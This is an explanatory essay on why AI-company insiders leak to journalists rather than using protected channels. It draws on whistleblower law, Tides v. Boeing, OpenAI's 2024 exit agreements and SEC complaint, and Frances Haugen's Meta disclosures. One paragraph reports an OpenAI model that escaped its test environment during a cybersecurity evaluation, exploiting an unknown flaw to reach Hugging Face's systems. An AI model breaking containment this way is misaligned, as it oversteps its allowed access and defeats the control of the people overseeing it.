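# Why AI insiders choose journalists over protected reporting channels

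## How leaking differs from protected reporting

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation by someone who works or used to work there. Researchers, engineers and safety testers at AI companies are unusually well placed to do it. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. They add that the United States mostly does not require outside audits or incident reports.

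An insider who sees a danger can go to a journalist or use a legally protected channel, such as a report to a regulator. California and the European Union have passed laws that cover some AI workers who report dangers, and several bills are before Congress, but many insiders still choose the press. American law covers little of what either route involves.

### Four routes for one test result

Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, describe a hypothetical case. A routine safety test shows that a company's new model will plan and carry out cyberattacks if someone makes a little effort to get around its safeguards. The testers think such attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to defeat, and it publicly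 misstates the test results.

Suppose one of the testers has the results on her laptop. She can make an internal report to her manager, a company hotline or the board. She can make an external report to a regulator, a prosecutor or a member of a legislature. She can leak the results by passing them to a journalist without the company's permission, most likely on a promise of anonymity. Or she can make a public disclosure by revealing them herself, in an interview or in a post under her own name. A leak becomes a public disclosure once the newspaper prints it, but the editor decides how much appears and when.

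Some of these disclosures are "protected reports", which means the law forbids the employer to retaliate against the insider at work, for example by dismissal or demotion. To qualify, a disclosure has to concern a subject the law covers and go to a recipient the law lists.

### What US law covers by default

No general federal statute protects whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives railways and food processing as examples. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the House of Representatives, says that technology has no such law. A tech worker has to rely on a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, which may not cover their case.

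State law fills part of the gap. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are based in California, where Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company. Courts in many states also let workers sue over a dismissal that violates a clear public policy. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, thinks such a claim might succeed for someone who lost a job over a serious AI risk. But LawAI warns that even a lawyer will often struggle to predict the outcome, so the tester has to decide what to do without knowing whether the law will protect her.

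These laws seldom list journalists as recipients of protected reports. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) accept that international best practice protects public disclosure of urgent or grave dangers, as the EU's whistleblower directive does on certain conditions. They nevertheless advise American lawmakers not to copy the idea, arguing that it is unprecedented in the US. "Unprecedented" is a little too strong, because a few narrow US laws do cover contact with the press, but AI employees generally can't expect that protection.

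### Tides v. Boeing

The leading example comes from Boeing, where in January 2007 Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides joined the group that audited the computer controls behind the company's financial reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires public companies to check such controls every year. It also forbids them to retaliate against employees who report securities fraud.

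From February, Tides and Neumann complained to managers, separately and repeatedly. They objected that outside contractors were helping to both design and audit the controls, and they believed unauthorised users could alter the audit ratings. In April a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* left messages for both men. Neither replied at first, because they hoped management would fix the problem. In late May she came to Neumann's house and he talked to her. Tides wrote to her in July, after a poor performance review, and forwarded internal emails from his Boeing computer. Her article ran on 17 July.

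Boeing suspected a leak before the article appeared. Its investigators monitored both men's work computers and email accounts and found the messages to the reporter. The company fired the men that autumn for releasing information without approval and treated the damage to its reputation as an aggravating factor.

The auditors sued and lost. Judge Silverman (2011), in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, wrote for a unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. The clause in question lists three kinds of recipient:

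- a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency
- a member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to investigate or stop the misconduct

The auditors argued that a newspaper story can, in the Act's words, "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator. Silverman replied that on this reading a disclosure to almost anyone would qualify, and the Act's list of recipients would be pointless. He contrasted the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees and protects "any disclosure" of certain kinds of wrongdoing. Courts have applied that law to government staff who went to the press. Congress therefore knew how to write a broad rule, but had written a narrow one for company employees. Much of what Tides sent the reporter repeated concerns he had already raised with management, but the list included management and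 not the press.

The ruling settles the meaning of only one clause. The panel declined to consider whether the clause next to it might cover the press, because the auditors had not raised the point in the lower court. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which argued the point for an advocacy group in the case, maintains in *Talking to the Press* that the decision broke with most precedent. The firm has an interest in saying so, but it lists decisions that protected contact with the media under nuclear, environmental, workplace-safety and anti-discrimination laws. A tester would have trouble fitting a concern about a dangerous AI model under any of those laws.

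Sarbanes-Oxley offers her only a little more. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the law may help staff of publicly traded companies with AI products if their disclosure involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. If her employer is publicly traded, she could argue that the false statements about the test misled investors. After Tides, she would have to make that argument to the SEC, Congress or her superiors.

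### Secrets and contracts

Protection from dismissal would not remove the tester's other legal risks. The test results may be a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Someone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can be sued or even prosecuted.

Since 2016, section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Exceptions to prohibitions*, has protected people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings under seal, and it extends to contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves notice of the immunity out of a confidentiality contract cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee over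 a trade secret.

A tester who suspects a breach of the law may show her results to a lawyer to ask what to do, or send them in confidence to a state attorney general. She loses the immunity if she sends the same file to a reporter, because publication is not "in confidence". The immunity covers only one kind of liability, and it does not protect someone who obtained the material by unlawful access or stop an employer from firing anyone.

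Contracts are a separate obstacle. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars an employee from revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI caused a scandal in 2024 by using both in its exit paperwork, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against genuine whistleblowers, but employees may not know that. Specialists told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, that broad NDAs deter people from reporting even when no court would enforce them (*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, 2026).

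### The right to talk about working conditions

Labour law protects some conversations with reporters. *Concerted Activity*, a page from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), describes a right to join with co-workers and go to the media about problems in the workplace. An employee can exercise this right alone when acting on the authority of others or trying to start group action. In one case the NLRB has publicised, an employer fired poultry workers after they discussed their grievances with a newspaper reporter. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* also counts talking to the news media about an unsafe or unhealthful workplace as protected, though a worker who suffers retaliation has only 30 days to complain.

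However, the complaint has to be about working conditions. Employees can lose the labour board's protection if they publicly disparage the employer's product without connecting the complaint to a labour dispute. If the testers together told a newspaper that management had cut their team and was making them work through the night, they would have a reasonable claim. But a warning that the model can attack a power grid is about a product, and the people at risk are mostly outside the company. The outcome would be harder to predict for a disclosure that mixes the two, such as a complaint that managers punish testers who report bad results.

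### Dangerous but perhaps legal

Even a tester who reports directly to a government agency instead of the press may not be protected, because most whistleblower protections cover reports of lawbreaking. Employees who signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) objected that many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

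Bullock and Arnold doubt that the tester at their imaginary company would have any remedy if she reported the results to the government and lost her job, because it is highly uncertain whether the company has done anything illegal before a disaster happens. After one, they think, an enterprising prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute to fit its behaviour. They were writing before California passed SB 53, which now protects certain safety staff who report a "catastrophic risk". That term requires a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Damage in the tens of millions of dollars would fall well short, so her case would depend on the number of people hurt.

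Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

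For decades, the Whistleblower Protection Act has covered reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law, but it applies only to government employees. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state whose protections go beyond legal violations, though LawAI describes a similar rule in Illinois. Elsewhere, most private employees who report an alarming test result are not protected unless the company may have broken a law. The trade-secret immunity also depends on a suspected violation.

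### Four measures for comparing the routes

Speed is the time between a disclosure and the first significant response from the company or an official. The *Post-Intelligencer* published less than two months after Neumann's interview. He and Tides complained to OSHA about their dismissal, waited more than nine months without a decision, and then went to court, which several of the laws OSHA enforces allow after 180 or 210 days. That was a wait for relief for the employees, which should be measured separately from how long a danger goes unaddressed.

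An insider's legal safety depends on what the law covers and how retaliation complaints are resolved in practice. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that protections generally do not cover an employer's lawsuit or internal investigation against the whistleblower. GAO reports that OSHA, which handles complaints under more than 20 statutes, found reasonable cause to believe retaliation had occurred in only 23 to 44 cases a year between 2018 and 2023. Another 700 to 870 complaints a year ended in settlements. These are counts, not success rates, but they suggest that whistleblowers who get relief will probably get it through a settlement.

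Leaking and protected reporting differ in who learns the insider's name, and how. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer. OSHA doesn't accept anonymous retaliation complaints, because it has to examine what the employer did to a particular person. Any agency may have to reveal a source in court. Anonymity can also weaken legal protection, because under the test in Tides an employee must show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report. A tester who stays completely hidden therefore has little to fear, but also has no retaliation claim. A leaker's anonymity depends on the reporter's discretion and on her own care with company equipment, which is where Boeing looked for evidence of leaks.

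The last measure is the chance that an authority acts. This means that a body with legal power takes a step such as opening an investigation, demanding documents, imposing a penalty or making a new rule, and that there is some evidence the disclosure prompted it. A company changing course because of bad publicity doesn't count, even though the change may be everything the insider wanted. A report to the right office may also lead to no action. If no law forbids the release of the tester's model, an official who believes every word she says may have nothing to enforce. Ganz and Koch consider an agency with the power to act as important as the protections, and they want it to have the technical expertise to judge the reports it receives.

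## OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024: one complaint taken to the press and to a regulator

In 2024, OpenAI insiders took much the same complaint about the contracts the company asked departing employees to sign to a reporter and then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI withdrew the most controversial terms six days after the first news story. The SEC received a complaint in June and has announced no action on it in the two and a half years since. The complainants are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same people went to both the reporter and the SEC.

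### How the exit papers worked

Employees who left OpenAI received a separation agreement that contained an NDA and a non-disparagement clause. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who saw a copy, reported that it forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

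Vested equity is the part of a company stake that an employee has already earned. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) explains that it often makes up most of a tech worker's pay, because people accept a lower salary in the hope of a large gain later. The article also cites an employment lawyer who considered the threat to take it back unusual. Sayidali and colleagues add that staff at private AI companies can often sell their equity only in sales the company arranges. The employer therefore keeps some control over the equity even after the employee has earned it.

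In a blog post on Piper's second article, Hasnain quotes a termination letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. Some people had only a week, according to Gizmodo.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to warn the public about the technology. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Futurism reported both his account of giving up the money and OpenAI's statement to Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both accounts can be true, because a threat to cancel equity can put pressure on anyone who believes it, even if the company never carries it out.

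The secrecy clause made the terms harder to challenge. Former employees who had signed could not safely ask old colleagues whether they had signed the same terms, and showing the agreement to a reporter would breach it.

### From the first story to the reversal

Vox published Piper's first article on Friday 17 May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his post, in which he promised that OpenAI would not take back vested equity from people who declined to sign. He accepted blame for the provision but wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

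Piper's second article, on 22 May, cast doubt on that. She had obtained many company documents, some signed by Altman and by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Business Insider dates Altman's signature to April 2023. Altman may have signed without reading closely, so his signature doesn't settle what he knew, but it made the apology much harder to defend.

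Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting that same Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a message sent to former employees on Thursday, in which OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed. The company also said it would remove the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and release former employees who had already agreed to it.

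OpenAI did not release former employees whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg described the release as covering a majority of past employees. OpenAI did not say how many people remained bound.

In a message to staff that was also leaked to Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Management had known of the problem for weeks before the public did. Kwon said the company had been working to fix it as quickly as possible, so a quieter correction may already have been under way. But the promise not to cancel equity came the day after the first article, and the message to former staff came the day after the second. The coverage very likely determined at least the timing.

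### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June, 12 days after the reversal, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
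- It will help set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

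OpenAI had just conceded much of the first request for its own former staff. The fourth request went well beyond anything OpenAI had offered, because former staff still had a duty of confidentiality. For example, a former safety tester could now call OpenAI reckless but could not publish the test results behind that view.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, insiders should use it first. Until then, they wanted insiders to remain free to go to the public. On this view, the press substitutes for a channel that companies and governments have failed to build.

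Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical of the letter because it made few specific allegations. The signatories may have left out specifics because their contracts still barred them from revealing confidential information, or because they had a general worry and no particular misconduct to report. Readers had no way to tell which explanation was right, and this is a real drawback of lifting a ban on criticism while keeping a ban on disclosing evidence.

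Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign openly. OpenAI's concession had protected former employees' equity, but current staff could still lose their jobs.

### Why the complaint went to a financial regulator

The SEC polices the securities markets and has no particular responsibility for AI safety. The complainants went to it because of Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule, published in eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule exempts agreements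 that protect certain information about a lawyer's representation of a client.

The rule suited OpenAI's insiders. Its wording applies to any "person", not only to companies with publicly traded shares, and OpenAI had no such shares. The insiders also did not need to show that a model was dangerous or that the danger was illegal. Sayidali and colleagues explain that imposing a silencing agreement violates the rule even if it silences no one. The main evidence was therefore the contracts, which the complainants could supply anonymously.

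Their lawyers knew the rule well. They hired Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the firm that had argued in the Tides case for protecting contact with the press. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, writes that the firm filed the first successful SEC case against restrictive NDAs, in 2015. The firm's press release, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

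- non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- a duty to keep the agreements secret even though they contained violations
- a waiver of the payments that Congress created for whistleblowers

The waiver matters because the SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) puts these awards at 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million. An employee who has waived the award has less reason to risk reporting.

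The complaint partly overlapped with Piper's story, especially on secrecy. She had described people who could not criticise OpenAI to anyone, but Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. An agreement could comply with the rule and still bar staff from speaking to journalists, as long as it left them free to contact the agency. The rule would also do little for a researcher who thought a model could help someone build a weapon, unless she could explain how that related to investors. Kohn tried to widen the inquiry by asking the SEC to investigate any underlying misconduct that employees had been too intimidated to disclose.

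Complainants also depend on the SEC to act, because only the SEC can bring a case under Rule 21F-17, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Expert QA SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies*. If it declines, a former employee cannot use the rule to sue the company herself.

### A confidential complaint in the newspapers

The complainants filed with the SEC in June 2024, and on 1 July their lawyers wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, urging an immediate investigation. The public learned of the complaint and the letter on 13 July from The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. The newspaper had obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade. His office told the Associated Press that legally protected whistleblowers had provided the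 letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

The law firm issued its press release the same day, with a link to a redacted copy of the letter. The firm said that the complaint and the identity of its clients had to stay confidential, and it would not say whether it had one client or several.

Unlike the Boeing auditors' disclosures, the letter went to Congress first, and Senator Grassley's office passed it to the press. Whether or not anyone planned it, this route got the insiders national coverage without, as far as anyone has reported, their handing a document to a journalist. But once Grassley's office had the letter, his staff could decide what to release and when. The route also depends on finding an interested legislator.

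The publicity led to more letters from Congress. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of any revised agreements and for records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. He also asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that time and how they had ended. He cited the whistleblowers' letter and the Post's reporting, and set a deadline of 15 August. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, also wrote to Altman, drawing on the Vox revelations and the open letter.

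These letters show that lawmakers had noticed, but they were only requests, and Grassley, then in the Senate minority, had little power to compel an answer. As official action, they fall short of an investigation or a penalty. The controversy may have had a greater effect in the longer term, since Bullock and Arnold credit it with helping to persuade lawmakers to propose the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025.

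### What the SEC has done since

As of December 2026, the SEC has announced no investigation, charge or penalty against OpenAI over the exit agreements. Kohn told the Post in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation. The SEC normally investigates in private and can close a case without telling the public, so it may have looked into the complaint, but that possibility is little help to an insider deciding where to take the next concern.

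The complaint produced no public result, even though it arrived when the SEC was actively enforcing Rule 21F-17. Sayidali and colleagues report that the agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, which ended that September, including one with an $18 million penalty. The agency's priorities then changed under the Trump administration. By March 2026, the law firm Debevoise, which advises companies, was telling clients that the SEC had de-emphasised enforcement of the rule.

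The SEC still penalizes companies for agreements like these. On 22 May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over separation agreements that made former employees give up whistleblower awards. The clause closely resembled the waiver that OpenAI's insiders had complained about. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that 148 people had signed, which suggests that the fine was set at $1,000 per contract.

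The legal theory behind the OpenAI complaint therefore still seems sound, but the likely penalty has shrunk. At the Foot Locker rate, 1,000 unlawful agreements would cost a company $1 million, about half of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. The complainants would also receive no award, because awards require penalties of more than $1 million.

OpenAI's early reversal may also have weakened the case for action. When the Post asked about the complaint, a spokeswoman said the company had already made important changes to its exit process (quoted in heise's *OpenAI*). Kohn had anticipated this defence in the letter to Gensler, noting that in 2015 the SEC penalised the contractor KBR over a confidentiality form even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording. But the SEC does give credit for prompt correction, as it did with Foot Locker, and an agency with many cases to choose from may see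 little urgency in one where the offending terms are mostly gone.

In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork with the SEC for a stock market listing (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). A listing would give its staff the limited Sarbanes-Oxley protections that the Boeing auditors invoked.

### What the quick reversal proves

The press was much faster than the regulator, but the comparison is a little unfair to the SEC because OpenAI had already dropped the terms that caused the most anger by the time the SEC received the complaint. The complainants also wanted things that neither a newspaper nor an apology from the company could deliver. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing an NDA for inspection, notify all current and former staff of the violations and of their right to report, pay a fine for each improper agreement,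 and correct the culture of secrecy that the agreements had created.

A voluntary change also leaves the law unchanged. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise not to enforce the terms would not stop another frontier developer from proposing similar ones. The SEC could have used a public order to warn the whole industry, at least about clauses that obstruct reports to the agency.

The reversal was also unusually easy for OpenAI to make. In a statement to CNBC quoted by Quartz, the company said it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who did not sign. If so, it gave up a power it had never used. Keeping that power would have meant a continuing dispute with its staff, nearly all of whom could expect to leave one day and had money directly at stake. Anyone could also judge the evidence, since understanding the clause and the signature beneath it required no knowledge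 of AI.

Few safety concerns have these advantages. The evidence is usually technical and confidential, experts may disagree about what it means, and fixing the problem may mean delaying a product the company badly wants to sell. The exit agreements case doesn't show that a leak about a dangerous model would get a comparable response within a week.

On 12 July, the day before it revealed the SEC complaint, the Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date in May. In his letter, Grassley repeats the accounts of employees who said the company had "squeezed" the process. When the story ran, the model had been on the market for two months, and OpenAI could not fix the hurried tests by deleting a clause, as it could with its exit agreements.

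Senator Schatz's office published a letter to OpenAI that raised both kinds of problem. The senators asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, which it had largely promised already. They also asked whether it would honour a pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the real percentage was. The May reversal had not covered the computing pledge.

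## Disclosures from Meta that went to regulators, Congress and the press together

In 2021, three years before the complaints about OpenAI's exit agreements, Facebook product manager Frances Haugen gave the same internal documents to a newspaper, the SEC and Congress. Her lawyers filed protected reports on her behalf. Other insiders at the company, which renamed itself Meta that October, have since combined these channels in different ways. These disclosures concern social media and virtual reality, but staff at an AI company would rely on many of the same federal laws.

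### How Haugen gathered her evidence

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work on misinformation. According to TIME's *Inside Frances Haugen's Decision to Take on Facebook*, she raised many concerns in her first three months, and her manager and longer-serving colleagues discounted them. She decided to go outside the company in December 2020, after Facebook broke up her former team, civic integrity. Facebook denies dissolving the team and says it spread its members across the company to give them more influence.

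That month she met Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, on a hiking trail near Oakland. She later told a *New York Times* columnist, whose piece *Deccan Herald* reprinted, that she had "auditioned" Horwitz for a while and found him less sensationalistic than the alternatives.

Haugen collected the documents from Workplace, Facebook's internal network, by looking up colleagues she admired and gathering their research briefs, slide decks and policy proposals. Her legal team said she photographed the material with her phone, according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021). Photographing it left no outgoing messages like the ones Boeing found on its auditors' work computers. She resigned in May 2021, after the company told her she could not work remotely from Puerto Rico.

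### What the lawyers added

A mutual colleague put Haugen in touch with Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that gives whistleblowers legal help. Its founder, John Tye, describes their first conversations in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021). He advised her to file with the SEC, but she hesitated because she did not want to treat the company as an adversary. Tye replied that a filing would trigger the protections against retaliation in the Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts, and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to bring a case.

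The SEC does not regulate teenagers' mental health or hate speech, so the lawyers had to argue that Facebook had deceived investors about them. They filed at least eight complaints for an "anonymous client", and CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* describes them. The complaints compared Facebook's public statements with its own research. For example, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress in March 2021 that he did not believe the platform harmed children, but the lawyers cited an internal finding that 13.5 percent of teenage girls on Instagram said the app worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury. Other complaints covered human trafficking, lenient treatment of celebrities and the audience figures Facebook gave advertisers.

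This approach suited Meta because it was publicly traded and made frequent statements to investors. An insider at a private AI developer would usually have fewer such statements to compare with the evidence.

According to TIME, the disclosures to the SEC and Congress began in late summer 2021, about eight months after Haugen first met Horwitz. *Could Facebook sue whistleblower Frances Haugen?* (Arbel, 2021) reports that Haugen's lawyers gave Congress redacted copies and also informed officials in California.

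### From anonymous source to Senate witness

The *Journal* began its series on 13 September and published 11 major articles. Haugen was still anonymous and at first wanted to stay that way. Tye told her that this was reasonable but that she could not speak publicly about policy and stay completely hidden. She revealed her name on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

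CBS obtained the confidential SEC complaints from a congressional source. Three years later, the confidential letter about OpenAI also reached the press through Congress.

On 7 October, Haugen offered redacted documents to a group that grew to include 17 other American news outlets. She thought the *Journal* could have published more, especially about countries where English is not the main language. The *Journal*'s team left the call early. The other outlets had agreed to publish on 25 October, but some stories appeared a few days earlier. Haugen got around the *Journal*'s choices by finding more editors, which was easier once she was famous.

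### Which steps the law protected

The SEC filings had the strongest protection. Tye said Haugen's confidentiality agreement with Facebook allowed her to communicate with the SEC and Congress, which is consistent with Rule 21F-17's ban on impeding reports to the SEC. There was some doubt about how far she was protected as a former employee. Tye expected courts to protect people from retaliation after they leave a job, as they have under other statutes. But lawyers quoted by Epstein Becker Green, a firm that represents employers, were unsure whether the protections for talking to Congress applied to her.

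Haugen's copying of the documents was harder to classify. Facebook executive Monika Bickert repeatedly called them "stolen". It would be difficult to accuse Haugen of breaking into anything, since many employees could open the same pages, but being allowed to read a document at work doesn't mean an employee may take a copy home.

The leak to the *Journal* exposed her to the most legal risk. In Michigan Public's *Facebook whistleblower isn't protected from possible company retaliation, experts say* (2021), whistleblower lawyers warned that Facebook could sue her for breach of contract if she had signed an NDA, and perhaps for defamation. Gregory Keating, who represents employers, added that some of the leaked documents appeared to be confidential communications with lawyers. David Colapinto, a partner in the firm that had argued for protecting disclosures to the press in the Tides case, told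 Arbel that Sarbanes-Oxley should cover her contact with reporters, but a court in California was unlikely to agree after Tides.

Filing with the SEC therefore did not make the leak legal. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, told the Senate that the company would never retaliate against someone for speaking to Congress, but she made no such promise about speaking to the press. A week later, Bickert was asked whether Facebook would sue and said she could not answer.

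No lawsuit against Haugen has become public. Eric Havian, a lawyer for whistleblowers, thought at the time that "her greatest protections are actually non-legal", because Facebook would damage its image by attacking her. If he was right, publicity gave her some protection that the law did not, but a less famous or less sympathetic source could not count on it.

### What the authorities did with the documents

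The first result came on 27 September 2021, two weeks after the series began, when Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In October its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, criticised Facebook for not being forthcoming about its special treatment of prominent users, as Michigan Public (2021) reported.

The SEC told *60 Minutes* that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists. Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints in February 2022 (Popovich, 2022, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*). Just Security suggested in 2021 that the SEC might pose a greater threat to the company than Congress, but state attorneys general later took the most consequential action.

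California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a nationwide investigation on 18 November 2021, 66 days after the first *Journal* article. On 24 October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court over features that they said addicted children, and others filed separate suits. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the investigation began in 2021, after Haugen came forward (CNN, 2023).

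The leaked documents were only part of the states' evidence. When announcing the lawsuit, the California Attorney General quoted an internal document, published by the *Journal*, that called young users "a valuable but untapped audience". But much of the complaint came from material that the states had gathered themselves. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) explains that many paragraphs of the 233-page complaint were redacted at first because Meta had marked the information as confidential. The leak gave officials a reason to investigate, and they then used their legal powers to obtain records that Haugen had not supplied.

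The trial began on 18 August 2026, and the states announced a settlement eight days later, nearly five years after the first article. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) puts the guaranteed payment at $12.1 billion over ten years, with another $5 billion if rival companies adopt similar protections. Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, an overnight block and an independent auditor, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The deal still needed court approval when the states announced it. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to News From The States.

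Haugen deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say which of her channels mattered most. The *Journal* had published the documents, and her lawyers had also informed California officials, who later helped lead the case. Others contributed too, including Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, who testified at the trial that the company had consistently put profit before safety, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

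The states could also use consumer protection laws that already banned misleading the public. At the federal level, insiders could report such conduct to the Federal Trade Commission, and a bill introduced in October 2026 would give the commission's sources new protections. An AI company that misstated its safety tests might face a similar claim.

### Meta's complaint about selective quotation

Meta has responded to these disclosures in much the same way each time. In October 2021, it said that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about the company (quoted in Fortune, 2021). Its example was an internal statement, quoted in the SEC complaint, that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Instagram replied that, on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue more often said the app had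 helped than harmed them.

Both findings can be true, and a reader who saw only the first would get a bleaker picture than the research supports. But the average offers little reassurance if a large group is seriously harmed. The reply also doesn't explain why the company kept the unfavourable results private.

An outsider cannot easily test a company's claim that a leak lacks context, because the company holds the rest of the documents. The states suing Meta could demand more records, but Meta still called their lawsuit "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", according to WDEF's *Meta deliberately targeted young users, ensnaring them with addictive tech, states claim*. A trial would have allowed Meta to show the jury what it thought was missing, but the settlement ended the case before a verdict.

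### The virtual reality researchers in 2025

On 8 September 2025, *The Washington Post* published allegations from six current and former Meta employees who had made disclosures to Congress and federal regulators. They said that after coming under scrutiny in 2021, Meta had its lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive research on young people who used its virtual reality products. The lawyers allegedly wanted to "establish plausible deniability" about harm, according to SpaceDaily's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025).

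In a later letter, Senator Marsha Blackburn and her colleagues wrote that researchers were told not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. The senators also accused Meta of using attorney-client privilege to conceal research and of requiring staff to destroy data. Meta rejected the allegations, saying it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in the division since the start of 2022.

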